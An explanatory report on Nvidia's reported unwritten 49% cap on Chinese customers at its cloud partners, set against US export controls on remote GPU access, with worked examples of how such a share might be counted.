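# Nvidia's unwritten 49% cap on Chinese customers at its cloud partners: terms, enforcement and relation to US export rules

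## Why Chinese companies rent Nvidia chips abroad

Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the chips used to train and run AI models. US export controls keep it from selling the best of these to China, but Chinese companies still use them by renting time on machines that others own in Malaysia, Japan or Norway. For years the US government mostly left this trade alone. On 3 November 2026, the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had begun to limit it privately by telling the cloud companies that buy its chips that Chinese customers may make up at most 49% of their business under new contracts ("the cap"). Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied giving this instruction, according to Stan (2026), *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports*.

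### From Nvidia to the renter

A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is a chip that carries out many simple calculations at the same time. Engineers first built GPUs to draw images for video games, but the design also suits AI, because training a model means repeating enormous multiplications until the model's predictions improve. Training a leading model takes many thousands of GPUs, wired together, for weeks or months. Analysts measure computing capacity in "H100-equivalents", after the Nvidia chip released in 2022. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses this unit to compare chip generations. Nvidia's B200 and B300, from the newer Blackwell generation, each count for more than one H100.

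At least two other businesses usually stand between Nvidia and the developer. Server makers such as Dell and Supermicro build the GPUs into servers, the computers that fill a data centre. A cloud provider buys the servers, powers and cools them, and rents them out, by the hour to small customers and for years at a time to large ones. Some cloud providers, such as Oracle, sell many kinds of computing, while a neocloud mainly rents out GPUs for AI. The developer gets an account and a network connection, sends in data and code, runs the training and downloads the finished model. This is called remote access, because the developer uses the chips over a network and never takes possession of them.

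Aolani, a neocloud founded in Singapore, is an example of this chain. In a press release of September 2026, Aolani (2026) described itself as an official Nvidia Cloud Partner since 2023 and announced 22,000 more GPUs for two sites in Malaysia and the Philippines, due in early 2027, which would bring its total above 48,000. The deal also included revenue sharing and credit support, so Aolani depends on Nvidia for part of its credit as well as for its chips. Aolani expected the deal to "unlock financing" for further growth. A month later it signed letters of intent for another 500 megawatts of data-centre capacity in Malaysia, where it had committed to about 80 megawatts in 2026. Xinhua's *Singapore firm plans for up to 500MW AI data center capacity* (2026) gives the intended customers as AI companies and "global hyperscalers", meaning the largest cloud companies.

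### What the export controls left out

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. It has widened the controls irregularly since then, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The aim was to limit the computing power available to Chinese companies for building the most capable military and civilian AI models.

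The controls have only ever covered chips above a threshold of computing power, and Nvidia designed weaker chips to fall below it. According to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, the US government also allows the H200, one generation behind Blackwell, into China case by case, though Nvidia has stopped selling the H200s for which it has licences. Stan notes that in 2025 Beijing barred foreign AI chips from data centres that receive state funds, to help Chinese chipmakers. A Chinese developer who wants Blackwell chips therefore cannot buy them lawfully at home.

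Chinese companies could still rent the chips abroad because export controls apply to shipments of goods. BIS can require a licence to ship a chip to China, directly or through Malaysia, but a chip that stays in Malaysia has not reached China, even if it runs a Chinese company's programs. According to TechSpot, US rules barred direct export of the most advanced GPUs to China but did not stop non-Chinese operators in permitted countries from buying them and reselling access as a cloud service. A data-centre executive in Singapore told TechSpot that this was "an obvious choice" for Chinese customers who wanted top hardware and a clean legal position.

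The gap was also large relative to the purpose of the controls, which blocked the hardware but left open many of its uses. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, argues that physical possession of chips still matters for some uses, such as autonomous weapons or decisions during battle, but that rented capacity is more than enough to train frontier models, analyse intelligence and meet most commercial needs. Carnegie identifies two lawful routes, through clouds in third countries and through clouds in the United States, and finds that companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, seem to have relied mainly on remote access to Nvidia chips.

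"Lawful" here reflects how providers, their lawyers and the press generally read the rules until November 2026. BIS has since made claims about the legal status of some earlier rentals to Chinese companies, and Morrison Foerster calls those claims "contestable".

### Attempts to close the gap

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have sorted every country into tiers. Close partners of the United States were in the top tier, while a broad middle tier, which included Switzerland and Saudi Arabia, would have had national quotas. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) explains that the rule measured chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of each operation. Each middle-tier country could have imported chips with a combined TPP of 790 million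 between 2025 and 2027, equivalent to about 50,000 H100s at roughly 15,800 TPP each. A country that aligned its export controls with the American ones could have received up to double that quota. Cloud providers vetted by the US government could have imported chips outside the quota.

Quotas of that size would have limited the rental trade in South-East Asia, at least for neoclouds that the US had not vetted. TechSpot reports that the rule would also have treated leasing restricted computing power abroad to Chinese customers as a breach of export controls in itself.

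In May 2025, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration's BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would write a replacement. According to Morrison Foerster, it was unclear for the next year and a half which parts of the rule still applied, since some of them restated earlier BIS guidance. BIS did not formally withdraw most of the rule until November 2026.

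In April 2025 Michael Lawler, a Republican representative from New York, introduced the Remote Access Security Act. He argued that "physical export controls" did not reach the cloud and that China had "a real tool to sidestep" them (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, Associated Press). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, from which BIS draws its powers, covers the movement of goods, and the bill would add remote access. Foreign entities would then need a BIS licence to use controlled items through a cloud network or anything similar, according to Bloomberg Government's *BGOV Bill Analysis* (2026).

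The House of Representatives passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to The Lobby's bill-tracking page, *Remote Access Security Act*. The Senate referred it to its Banking Committee and has not passed it. Congress may still restrict remote access through the annual defence bill. On 3 December 2026 the committee's chair, Tim Scott, for the first time backed a set of chip bills that lawmakers want to attach to it, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal reports that one of them contains language, supported by Senator Dave McCormick, against Chinese use of advanced chips in overseas data centres. Faisal does not say that this language comes from Lawler's bill, and congressional leaders had not released the defence package's text as of 4 December.

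BIS acted before the Senate did, with a remote access rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. The rule requires licences for chips used in data centres that give Chinese companies significant computing power. McQue (2026), in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, described it for the American broadcaster NPR as closing a loophole. News of Nvidia's cap broke two weeks before the rule took effect, when Nvidia was asking its partners to turn away customers that most partners believed they could lawfully serve.

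### How much capacity Chinese companies rent

The largest reported deal is between Oracle and Tencent, the Chinese internet company behind WeChat. *Tencent leases 100,000 Oracle AI chips abroad in a $7bn deal* (Dina, 2026) reports the terms that people familiar with the matter gave the Financial Times. Tencent would pay about $7 billion, about 30% of it upfront, to lease about 100,000 advanced chips in several South-East Asian data centres for five years. Tencent's executives said that new computing power would go first to training bigger versions of Hunyuan, its family of AI models, and then to running them. Later, Tencent's own cloud arm might rent it out.

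Tencent's $7 billion deal with Oracle for 100,000 chips over five years comes to about $1.60 per chip per hour. Downing (2026), in *Tencent scores 100,000 offshore AI chip deal with Oracle for $7 billion*, puts the price at 43% below the standard rate for an H100. The size of the contract, the payment in advance and the type of chip may explain some of that discount. Neither company has said which chips Tencent is renting, so it is hard to convert the deal into H100-equivalents.

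ByteDance has an agreement with Aolani for 36,000 chips, according to the Russian trade site ServerNews' *NVIDIA ограничила сотрудничество облачных провайдеров с Китаем* (2026). Aolani puts its own total at just over 48,000 GPUs by early 2027. If that total includes all of ByteDance's chips, one Chinese customer would take about three quarters of Aolani's GPUs. ServerNews also lists a deal for Datasection, a Japanese neocloud, to supply Tencent with tens of thousands of B200 and B300 chips.

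Smaller contracts can matter just as much to a young provider. Nscale, a British neocloud, rented a little over 2,000 B200s in Norway to Spring, a ByteDance subsidiary in Singapore. Morales (2026), in *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips*, found that this one customer brought in 73% of Nscale's revenue in 2025. Nscale's filings for a US stock-market listing did not mention ByteDance directly, and a supporting document named Spring only as a significant customer. Morales adds that the contract helped Nscale win deals worth billions of dollars with Microsoft and with Anthropic, the American AI developer. A large Chinese tenant that signs early gives a neocloud a record to show other customers. Some tenants are much less well known than ByteDance. The Chinese company INF Tech, for example, rented 2,300 Blackwell GPUs through a data centre in Indonesia, according to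 *Remote Access Security Act*, a post by the data-centre contractor Introl.

Nobody outside the industry knows how many Nvidia chips Chinese companies rent abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) cites a forecast from the South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper, that China would have the use of 2.8 million H100-equivalents through foreign clouds alone by the end of 2027, up from 1 million in 2026. The forecast predates the remote access rule.

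*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, an independent estimate posted in May 2026, started with the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide since 2022, about 16 million of them held by the main American cloud providers, and subtracted what American AI labs rent. It concluded that Chinese companies could be using anywhere from 670,000 to 9 million. The 1 million reported for 2026 is near the bottom of that range, which makes it plausible but doesn't confirm it. The deals named above total perhaps 150,000 to 250,000 chips, or at most half a million H100-equivalents even if each chip counts as two H100s. Either the 1 million figure is too high or at least half of the trade runs through contracts that the press has not found. The second seems more likely, given how little providers disclose. ChinaTalk complains that the US government also lacks this information, and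 wants cloud providers to be required to check who their customers are, as banks do.

### Smuggling

The other way to get the chips is to smuggle them into China. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, estimates that smugglers had brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Its middle estimate is 660,000, about a third of China's computing power at the time. The low end has the firmest support, since indictments and press investigations alone point to nearly 300,000. The higher figures include an allowance for undetected smuggling.

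Smuggled chips are expensive. ServerNews cites a set of B300s that sold in China for 18.5 million yuan (about $2.8 million), nearly five times the official price abroad of $600,000. A lawful lease in Malaysia looks cheap by comparison, and a crackdown on smuggling is likely to push more Chinese demand towards the cloud.

Earlier in 2026, in the biggest criminal case, US prosecutors charged several senior employees of the server maker Supermicro with smuggling around $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia servers into China. A court has apparently not yet tested the charges, as Stan, writing in November, mentions no verdict.

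A company that rents out chips may also be suspected of smuggling them. Megaspeed, a Singapore neocloud that Alice Huang founded in 2023, won Nvidia's approval within four days of its creation and grew into Nvidia's largest customer in South-East Asia, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026). It sells computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Malaysia and elsewhere in the region. As Tang reports, it is also suspected of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China itself, and in late November Bloomberg found that two Chinese firms had installed Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre linked to Huang.

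## What Nvidia reportedly told its cloud partners

Nearly everything known about the cap comes from a Financial Times article published on 3 November 2026. Five people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that Nvidia had instructed its cloud customers to sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese companies. Their names and employers are not public. Nvidia gave the instruction orally, so journalists had no document to check the accounts against.

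By the next day, news sites in English, Chinese, Russian and Ukrainian had repeated the story, but they were all relaying one report rather than confirming it independently. ServerNews and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tells data center operators to limit business from Chinese customers* both credit the Financial Times for the terms. InternetUA's *Nvidia зобов'язала дата-центри продавати щонайменше 51% послуг не китайським клієнтам* (2026), one of the fuller summaries, took its text from another Ukrainian site. The news agency AFP contacted Nvidia and received a statement, but no confirmation.

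There are still decent reasons to believe the story. Five people is a lot of sources for an unwritten instruction, and Nvidia did not deny it when it had an easy chance to. A company in Singapore also treated the cap as a practical problem, saying that strict enforcement would "certainly" hurt business, according to ServerNews. The company's reason, according to *媒体：英伟达要求数据中心客户减少对华业务* (Sputnik, 2026), is that a provider outside the United States struggles to find enough non-Chinese customers. The company's comments are weaker support than they sound, since it may only have been reacting to what a journalist told it.

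### When the instruction began

The public learned of the cap on 3 November, but partners had heard of it earlier. According to InternetUA, the five people said that Nvidia had told its cloud customers "in recent months", which means some time in the autumn, or possibly the summer. No more exact date has come out, and there may not be a single one, because Nvidia's sales force and regional teams passed the instruction on in conversation. One partner could easily have heard it weeks before another.

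The cap covers only new contracts, so which leases it covers depends on when Nvidia told each provider about it. A lease signed in early October could be an existing agreement for one provider and a new contract for another. Judging a particular provider therefore requires knowing when its contact at Nvidia first raised the limit. For partners that Nvidia had told by 3 November, that is the latest likely date.

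Nvidia gave the instruction before the remote access rule took effect on 19 November, so it was not responding to the rule as published. Nvidia may well have known that a similar rule was coming.

### The terms

The Financial Times described a minimum for non-Chinese business, and some headlines turned it into a maximum of 49% for Chinese business. The two are equivalent if every customer is either a Chinese company or a non-Chinese one. They differ if customers include universities, ministries or other bodies that are not companies, and it is unclear how Nvidia would classify these.

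Either way, the cap limits a share, so a provider can take on as much new Chinese business as it likes if it finds slightly more business elsewhere. If Nvidia counts GPUs, a neocloud that signs a new contract the size of ByteDance's 36,000-chip agreement with Aolani would also have to rent about 37,500 GPUs to non-Chinese companies under new contracts. The national quotas in the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule, by contrast, were fixed amounts. A limit on the share most constrains small neoclouds with one large Chinese tenant. A company of Oracle's size could probably sign another lease like Tencent's without coming near 49%.

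InternetUA and ServerNews both report that the cap applies to Nvidia's customers worldwide, not only to data centres in Asia. However, a reporter who asked the Chinese foreign ministry about the article said that Nvidia had instructed "some" of its data-centre partners. Both versions could be true if Nvidia intends the limit for everyone but its regional teams have so far raised it only with partners that have many Chinese customers. So if a European provider says that Nvidia never mentioned a cap, that is believable and doesn't disprove the story.

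Existing agreements are exempt, according to the same five people cited by Stan. InternetUA specifies that the exemption covers current rental agreements, so "new contracts" most naturally means new leases between a provider and its customers rather than new chip orders from Nvidia. A provider that already depends on Chinese tenants can keep them until their leases run out, which may take years. Tencent's lease from Oracle runs for five. A provider may therefore have a large majority of Chinese customers today and still be within the cap.

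It is unclear whether extending or renewing an exempt old lease creates a new contract. If it doesn't, a provider could keep a Chinese tenant indefinitely by extending its lease. It is also unclear whether Nvidia counts exempt leases toward a provider's overall share. If it does, a provider already above 49% couldn't sign new Chinese customers until its share fell. If it doesn't, the provider could give Chinese customers up to 49% of its new business immediately.

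Nvidia had set no such limit before, according to Stan, and Tom's Hardware also calls the policy new. ServerNews reports that Nvidia had already drawn up a "white list" of organisations that had passed its checks against resale into China. Unlike those checks, the cap concerns who uses chips that stay where Nvidia sold them, which Nvidia had previously left to its partners.

### Services, revenue or GPUs

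Outlets disagree about what the 51% is a share of. Summaries in English, Russian and Ukrainian all use the word "services", as does the question put to the foreign ministry in Chinese. The Financial Times almost certainly used it too, since several people translated or summarised its article separately and chose the same word. "Services" is the best wording available, but it is vague, because it could mean a cloud provider's revenue, the hours of computing it sells or the chips it sets aside.

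Udinmwen (2026), in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* on the technology site TechRadar, describes the figure as a "51% non-China revenue threshold". There is no sign that TechRadar had its own source for the word "revenue", which looks like an attempt to give "services" a definite meaning. Revenue would be a convenient measure, because providers already record it in their accounts.

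CNBC returned to the subject on 26 November, reporting that sellers of Nvidia chips were now refusing to supply neoclouds that rent any capacity to Chinese firms, according to *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). Some accounts of CNBC's report also describe the earlier, milder limit as half of a customer's GPUs. If that wording is accurate and comes from CNBC's own sources, it is the closest there is to a second confirmation that the cap existed. CNBC may instead have been paraphrasing the Financial Times from memory.

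Whether the cap is measured by revenue or by GPUs can determine whether a provider is within it. Tencent reportedly got its chips from Oracle at 43% below a standard rate. If a Chinese tenant with the same discount took 60% of a neocloud's GPUs and everyone else paid full price, the tenant would bring in only about 46% of the revenue, so the neocloud would be within the cap by revenue but well over it by GPUs. Whether the cap is 49% or 50% hardly matters, because the difference is only 100 GPUs for a provider with 10,000, and few large leases will fall that close to the limit.

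The difference between services and GPUs is larger still for a provider with a wide range of products. Oracle also sells databases, storage and ordinary computing, mostly to customers who have nothing to do with China. If all of this counts as services, Oracle could rent most of its Nvidia chips to Chinese companies and stay within the cap, which it couldn't do if only GPUs count. The two readings have nearly the same effect on a neocloud, which sells little besides GPU time.

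Only so much can be inferred from the reported wording, because the Financial Times condensed into one sentence what five people told it about some of the conversations between Nvidia's salespeople and partners. The word "services" may be Nvidia's own term or a journalist's summary of several slightly different recollections. If one regional team told a provider "revenue" and another team told a different provider "GPUs", both providers could be telling the truth.

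Other variations are loose paraphrases. Tom's Hardware refers to a provider's "overall business", and Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, to a "51% non-Chinese quota", but neither phrase adds a term to the cap. The headline from the Russian business agency Prime (2026), *Nvidia хочет сократить число своих клиентов из Китая* ("Nvidia wants to reduce the number of its clients from China"), is more misleading. A limit on the number of clients would be almost useless, because a neocloud could rent three quarters of its chips to ByteDance and still comply by signing two small European start-ups, which would make two thirds of its customers non-Chinese.

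The reported terms also don't require partners to "reduce" or "trim" their Chinese business, although several headlines say Nvidia told them to. A provider whose Chinese customers make up a tenth of its business could let them grow to nearly half. A provider far above 49% can keep its existing leases, though its Chinese share may fall as they expire.

Reports differ on how they describe the customers, which would matter if the difference were deliberate. ServerNews describes the 51% as going to companies "not linked to China", while most outlets say "non-Chinese companies". A Malaysian company with a large Chinese shareholder is arguably linked to China without being Chinese. The term "non-Chinese" is also unclear for companies like Spring, ByteDance's subsidiary in Singapore. Counting Spring as non-Chinese would defeat the purpose of the cap, so Nvidia presumably looks at who owns a customer,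 but the reported terms don't specify this.

### What Nvidia and Beijing said

Asked about the article, Nvidia told AFP that "America cannot win the AI race unless America's AI infrastructure wins worldwide," Stan reports. In InternetUA's account, the longest, Nvidia said that American developers of models and applications need data centres and cloud platforms built on American chips to compete in the world market. It said long-standing US policy encourages cloud services to use American infrastructure and helps them win customers in any region. It added that the United States has consistently supported building such infrastructure around the world, and that this brings prosperity, influence and jobs at home.

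Nvidia's statement did not mention the 51% or Chinese customers, and it is about as consistent with Nvidia having given the instruction as with Nvidia not having given it. Read as a comment on the cap, the remark about winning customers in any region sounds like an objection to turning Chinese companies away. But Nvidia could use the same reasoning to defend a 49% limit, which, unlike a complete ban, would keep many of those companies on American chips.

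Nvidia's refusal to deny the story is modest evidence that the instruction existed, and it is more informative than anything in the statement. If the story was false, Nvidia could easily have said so, and it had good reason to, because the report could lead its partners and Chinese customers to believe it was restricting their business. But large companies often decline to discuss their dealings with customers, whether a story is right or wrong.

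The Chinese government's first response was mild. At the foreign ministry's regular press conference on 3 November, a reporter said the move might restrict Chinese companies' access to key AI technology and asked for a reaction. The spokeswoman, Mao Ning, replied that she did not know the details, and that China had always held that all parties should cooperate on fair, transparent and non-discriminatory principles. This version is from the state broadcaster CCTV, reported by 王 (2026) in *外交部回应“英伟达要求其合作伙伴必须将至少51％的服务提供给非中国企业”有关报道*. In Stan's slightly different version, Mao hoped all parties would provide a fair "business environment" for companies from every country. Neither version has her criticising Nvidia by name, blaming Washington or threatening a response.

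Mao said she did not know about the cap, so her reply is not evidence of whether it exists. A stronger protest would have been a little awkward, because the Chinese government keeps foreign AI chips out of its own state-funded data centres.

### Why 51%, and whether Washington asked for it

No public account explains why the cap is 49%, so the reasons can only be inferred from the number itself. The obvious guess is that it leaves at least 51%, the smallest whole-percentage majority, for other customers, so a partner that complies can describe itself as mainly serving non-Chinese customers. The cap also probably loses Nvidia relatively little business. Chinese companies rent a lot of computing power abroad, and the cap leaves room for much of that demand as long as the provider is growing elsewhere. If Nvidia had wanted to get Chinese users off its chips, it would presumably have chosen a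 much lower figure.

It is also not known whether the US government asked for the cap. Summaries of the article mention the cap alongside Washington's efforts to close the cloud route. Those efforts explain why partners might have expected some limit, but they don't show that an official requested this one. Congress and BIS were already working on their own limits when the story broke. Nvidia could have acted on a private request, or it could have moved first, hoping to show that the industry could restrain itself and to get a milder rule in return.

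Nvidia may have had a commercial motive as well. As Stan notes, it also backs the financing of data centres, and its deal with Aolani included credit support. A neocloud that earns most of its money from one Chinese tenant could fail if Washington suddenly forbade the lease, and Nvidia could then lose a customer and some of the money it had put at risk. On that reading, the cap is partly a lender's limit on how much a borrower can depend on one kind of customer. Nvidia would have had reason to set it even if no official had raised the matter. This motive would also explain why Nvidia left existing leases alone, since breaking them would have caused the losses it wanted to avoid.

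## Counting the Chinese share of a provider's business

Nvidia has published no definition of the 49%, and the reported wording, a share of "services", doesn't specify what to count. Anyone checking a provider has to decide what unit to use, which contracts and dates to include, how much of the company to examine, and which customers are Chinese. Any one of these choices can change whether a provider exceeds the cap. Figures below for unnamed providers are invented for illustration, while those for named companies come from the public record.

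### GPUs, hours, revenue or contract value

Suppose a provider has 1,000 GPUs running round the clock. It rents 480 to Chinese customers at $4 an hour and 520 to other customers at $3. Chinese customers use 48% of the GPU-hours, so the provider is within the cap by that measure. But they pay $1,920 of the $3,480 that comes in each hour, or about 55%, so it is over the cap if the share is measured by revenue. The two shares differ only because the prices do. Which measure is stricter varies by provider, since Chinese customers might pay more because fewer providers will serve them, or less because they sign very large leases, as Tencent reportedly did with Oracle.

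Counting GPUs gives the same answer as counting GPU-hours only when every GPU is busy. If the same provider had another 200 unrented GPUs, Chinese customers would hold 40% of its installed GPUs but still 48% of those it rents out. If instead the non-Chinese customers paid by the hour and left their 520 GPUs idle 40% of the time, the Chinese share of GPU-hours would rise to 61%.

Contract value can produce a much larger gap. If the Chinese leases in the example run for five years and the others for one, the provider has signed about $84 million of Chinese business and $14 million of other business, so the Chinese share is 86%. The size of Tencent's lease from Oracle also depends on the measure used. The contract is worth about $7 billion, or $1.4 billion a year if Oracle spreads the revenue evenly, but the upfront payment alone is about $2.1 billion. Annual revenue is the fairest of these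 amounts for comparing a long lease with a short one.

A plain count of GPUs also gives an old chip the same weight as a new one. If the 480 Chinese-rented chips each had twice the TPP of the other 520, Chinese customers would have 65% of the computing power. A provider could lower its Chinese share under this count by buying cheap, outdated GPUs and renting them to anyone who isn't Chinese. The share also depends on whether chips from other makers count, though Nvidia presumably cares about its own. A provider that rents 700 of its 1,000 Nvidia GPUs to Chinese customers, and 500 AMD chips to everyone else, is at 70% if only Nvidia's chips count and 47% if all of them do.

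The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has written a percentage limit that is much more specific than Nvidia's, because it defines the unit, the denominator and the period. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets the conditions under which BIS will consider licences to sell chips such as the H200 to China. The combined total processing performance (TPP) of a product exported to China and Macau may be at most 50% of the combined TPP of the same product shipped to customers in the United States for use there, counted from the first commercial shipment in the United States to the date of the licence application.

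Nvidia's 49% cap is a share of a provider's total services, since the reported instruction is that at least 51% go to non-Chinese companies. BIS instead compares Chinese shipments with American ones, so at the limit China gets one chip for every two that stay in the United States, or a third of the combined total. If Nvidia's 49% were likewise a percentage of non-Chinese business, the ceiling would be about 33% of the whole.

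Nvidia's cap most likely counts GPUs. According to Stan, CNBC described the limit as half of a customer's GPUs. Faisal (2026), in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*, reports that Nvidia now asks neoclouds for each customer's capacity needs, which would let it calculate a share of capacity but not of revenue. This evidence is thin, and Nvidia's sales staff may not all mean the same unit.

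### New contracts or the whole business

Suppose a provider leases 8,000 of its 10,000 GPUs to Chinese firms and then adds 4,000 GPUs. If the cap applies only to new contracts, and these cover exactly the 4,000 new GPUs, the provider may lease 1,960 of them to Chinese firms. It would then be leasing 9,960 of its 14,000 GPUs, or 71%, to Chinese firms and still comply. If the cap applies to the whole business, the provider is over it at 57% even if it leases none of the new GPUs to Chinese firms. To get down to 49% without ending a lease, it would have to add 6,327 GPUs in total and lease them all to other customers.

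The reported exemption for existing agreements, which Stan takes from the Financial Times, fits the first reading better. CNBC's description fits the second, because it says Nvidia won't sell to anyone who rents more than half of their GPUs to Chinese firms and mentions no exception for old leases, though CNBC may have shortened a longer rule.

Counting only new contracts can be stricter than counting the whole business. For example, an established provider might rent 10,000 GPUs to non-Chinese customers, then add 4,000 and lease 3,000 of those to its first large Chinese tenant. Chinese customers would then account for 21% of its whole business but 75% of its new contracts. If Nvidia looks only at new contracts, this provider is in breach, while the one at 71% complies. That seems an odd result for a rule meant to limit reliance on Chinese customers, and Nvidia may not have thought it through.

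A new contract can also cover old GPUs, as when a lease on 1,000 GPUs ends and another customer takes them over. In the example with 4,000 added GPUs, this would raise the total under new contracts to 5,000 and the Chinese allowance to 2,450.

Conversely, an old lease can cover chips that have yet to arrive. Aolani has about 26,000 chips now and expects another 22,000. If it has to supply ByteDance's 36,000 from that total, at least 10,000 must come from the new batch. If Nvidia applies the cap to new agreements, a lease signed before its instruction would be exempt, and Aolani could still offer Chinese customers 49% of whatever it signs next. If Nvidia counts new chips instead, ByteDance alone would take at least 45% of the batch, leaving room for fewer than 800 more GPUs for Chinese customers.

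The measurement period matters most for young companies, which sign a few big contracts at irregular intervals. Suppose a neocloud leases 1,000 GPUs to a Chinese firm from January and 1,100 to a European one from July. The Chinese firm accounts for 100% of its leased GPUs until the end of June, 48% from July, and 65% of GPU-hours over the whole year. The provider would comply if Nvidia checked its current leases at the end of the year, but would fail if Nvidia checked them before July or counted the whole year's usage.

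Checking the share at every signing would be the strictest approach, since no new provider could take a Chinese customer first. Nscale more or less started with one, as ByteDance's subsidiary Spring brought in 73% of its revenue in 2025, before much larger deals with Microsoft. Measuring the share over about a year would be more workable, and might be what a salesperson means by a share of someone's business, but no account of the cap mentions a period.

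### One site, one company or a group

Chinese demand isn't spread evenly across a provider's data centres. A hypothetical company has 5,000 GPUs in Malaysia, of which Chinese customers rent 4,000, and 5,000 in Norway, of which they rent 500. The Chinese share is 80% at the Malaysian site, 10% at the Norwegian site and 45% across the company. If the company's parent also owns a second cloud business with 5,000 GPUs and no Chinese customers, the share across the group is 30%.

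The reports all describe an instruction to cloud providers about their business, so the natural approach is to count by company. But it can be unclear which company to count, because providers often put each data centre into a separate subsidiary to give lenders a claim on that site and its chips. If the subsidiary is the buyer on Nvidia's invoice, counting by company means counting by site. Counting across the whole corporate group avoids this, but it lets a provider with a large parent offset nearly any amount of Chinese business.

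This choice interacts with the remote access rule, which applies a fixed TPP threshold to a single data centre or to several linked ones. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing they provide to Chinese customers from the rest. Separation wouldn't affect compliance with a company-wide cap, but if Nvidia counts site by site, a data centre reserved for Chinese customers would have a 100% Chinese share and exceed the cap. A provider would therefore want to know how Nvidia counts before following that advice.

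### Which customers are Chinese

A customer's place of registration is the easiest fact to look up but the least useful for measuring the Chinese share. A provider that counted this way could rent all its GPUs to Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance and report a Chinese share of zero. Tencent and Alibaba give the Cayman Islands as their place of incorporation in their annual reports, and ByteDance's parent company is also registered there.

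The customer's own headquarters are a better guide. Tencent is based in Shenzhen, Alibaba in Hangzhou and ByteDance in Beijing. But this test misses Spring, which has its address in Singapore, and any Chinese group can set up a similar subsidiary in a few days. Checking where the customer's ultimate parent has its headquarters solves this problem. The remote access rule applies if either the customer's own headquarters or its ultimate parent's are in a listed country such as China, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Morrison Foerster notes that the rule treats Hong Kong as part of China, but no report of Nvidia's cap mentions Hong Kong.

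The tests give different answers for real companies, whether or not each of them rents GPUs:

| Company | Registered in | Own headquarters | Ultimate parent's headquarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | Cayman Islands | China | China |
| Spring, owned by ByteDance | Singapore | Singapore | China |
| Tesla's Shanghai subsidiary | China | China | United States |

Tesla's subsidiary counts as Chinese under some tests but not others. It is registered in China and has its address there, but few people would call Tesla a Chinese company. If Nvidia aims to limit how much computing power Chinese-controlled businesses get, the nationality of the ultimate parent should determine whether a customer counts as Chinese.

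Even a headquarters test fails when a company moves. Manus, a developer of AI agents with Chinese founders, moved its headquarters from China to Singapore in 2025. Under that test it stopped being Chinese, though its founders had not changed. A provider would have to decide whether to consider only the headquarters address or also where the executives and engineers work.

Some companies have no majority owner. In January 2026 much of TikTok's American business passed to a joint venture in which ByteDance kept just under 20%. The venture is registered and headquartered in the United States, and ByteDance's stake is too small to make it the parent. But the venture still has a link to China, which would matter if ServerNews is right that the 51% must go to companies "not linked" to the country.

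A fixed ownership percentage could settle such cases, and one US rule already uses one. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule in the Federal Register (2025) extends the restrictions on companies on certain US lists to their foreign affiliates, using a 50% ownership standard modelled on Treasury Department practice. The bureau's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) suspends the rule until 10 January 2027. The rule also covers only companies on those lists and their affiliates, not Chinese companies in general.

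The 50% ownership standard is useful for finding a joint venture's ultimate parent, but it does not reliably show the parent's own nationality. TikTok's chief executive, Shou Zi Chew, told the US Congress in 2023 that global investors owned about 60% of ByteDance, so by this standard ByteDance would not be a Chinese company. The parent's nationality therefore has to be determined by where it is headquartered.

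Public filings are of limited help in counting a provider's Chinese customers. International and American accounting standards both require companies to report revenue by country, but each company chooses how to assign customers to countries and only has to disclose its method. Nvidia used to sort revenue by customers' billing addresses and now sorts it by the location of their headquarters, according to Slashdot's *Nvidia Stopped Disclosing Singapore Sales As Revenues Hit $104 Billion* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times article. As a result, Nvidia no longer reports revenue for Singapore separately, although its business there brought in $104 billion in 2025.

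Nvidia already sorts its own customers by headquarters, so it would probably sort its partners' customers the same way when applying the cap. This would also roughly match the legal test. The switch is only weak evidence, though, because Nvidia's accounts cover the companies that buy its chips, not the tenants who use them.

Filings are better at revealing dependence on one customer. Under both sets of standards, a company must say when a single customer provides 10% or more of its revenue, and it must count businesses it knows to be under common control as one customer. It doesn't have to name the customer. Nscale named Spring in its filings but not Spring's owner, so a reader could easily miss that the customer was ultimately Chinese-owned. Spring adds 73 percentage points to the Chinese share of Nscale's 2025 revenue if customers are counted by ultimate parent, and nothing if they are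 counted by place of registration.

### Resellers and end users

All of these tests apply to the company that signs the contract, which may not be the company that uses the chips. Suppose a provider has 10,000 GPUs and rents 3,000 directly to Chinese firms, 3,000 to a reseller in Singapore and 4,000 to other non-Chinese customers. The reseller has Singaporean owners and rents 2,500 of those GPUs to Chinese firms. The provider's Chinese share is then 30% by direct customer and 55% by end user, but its own contracts and invoices would show only the 30%.

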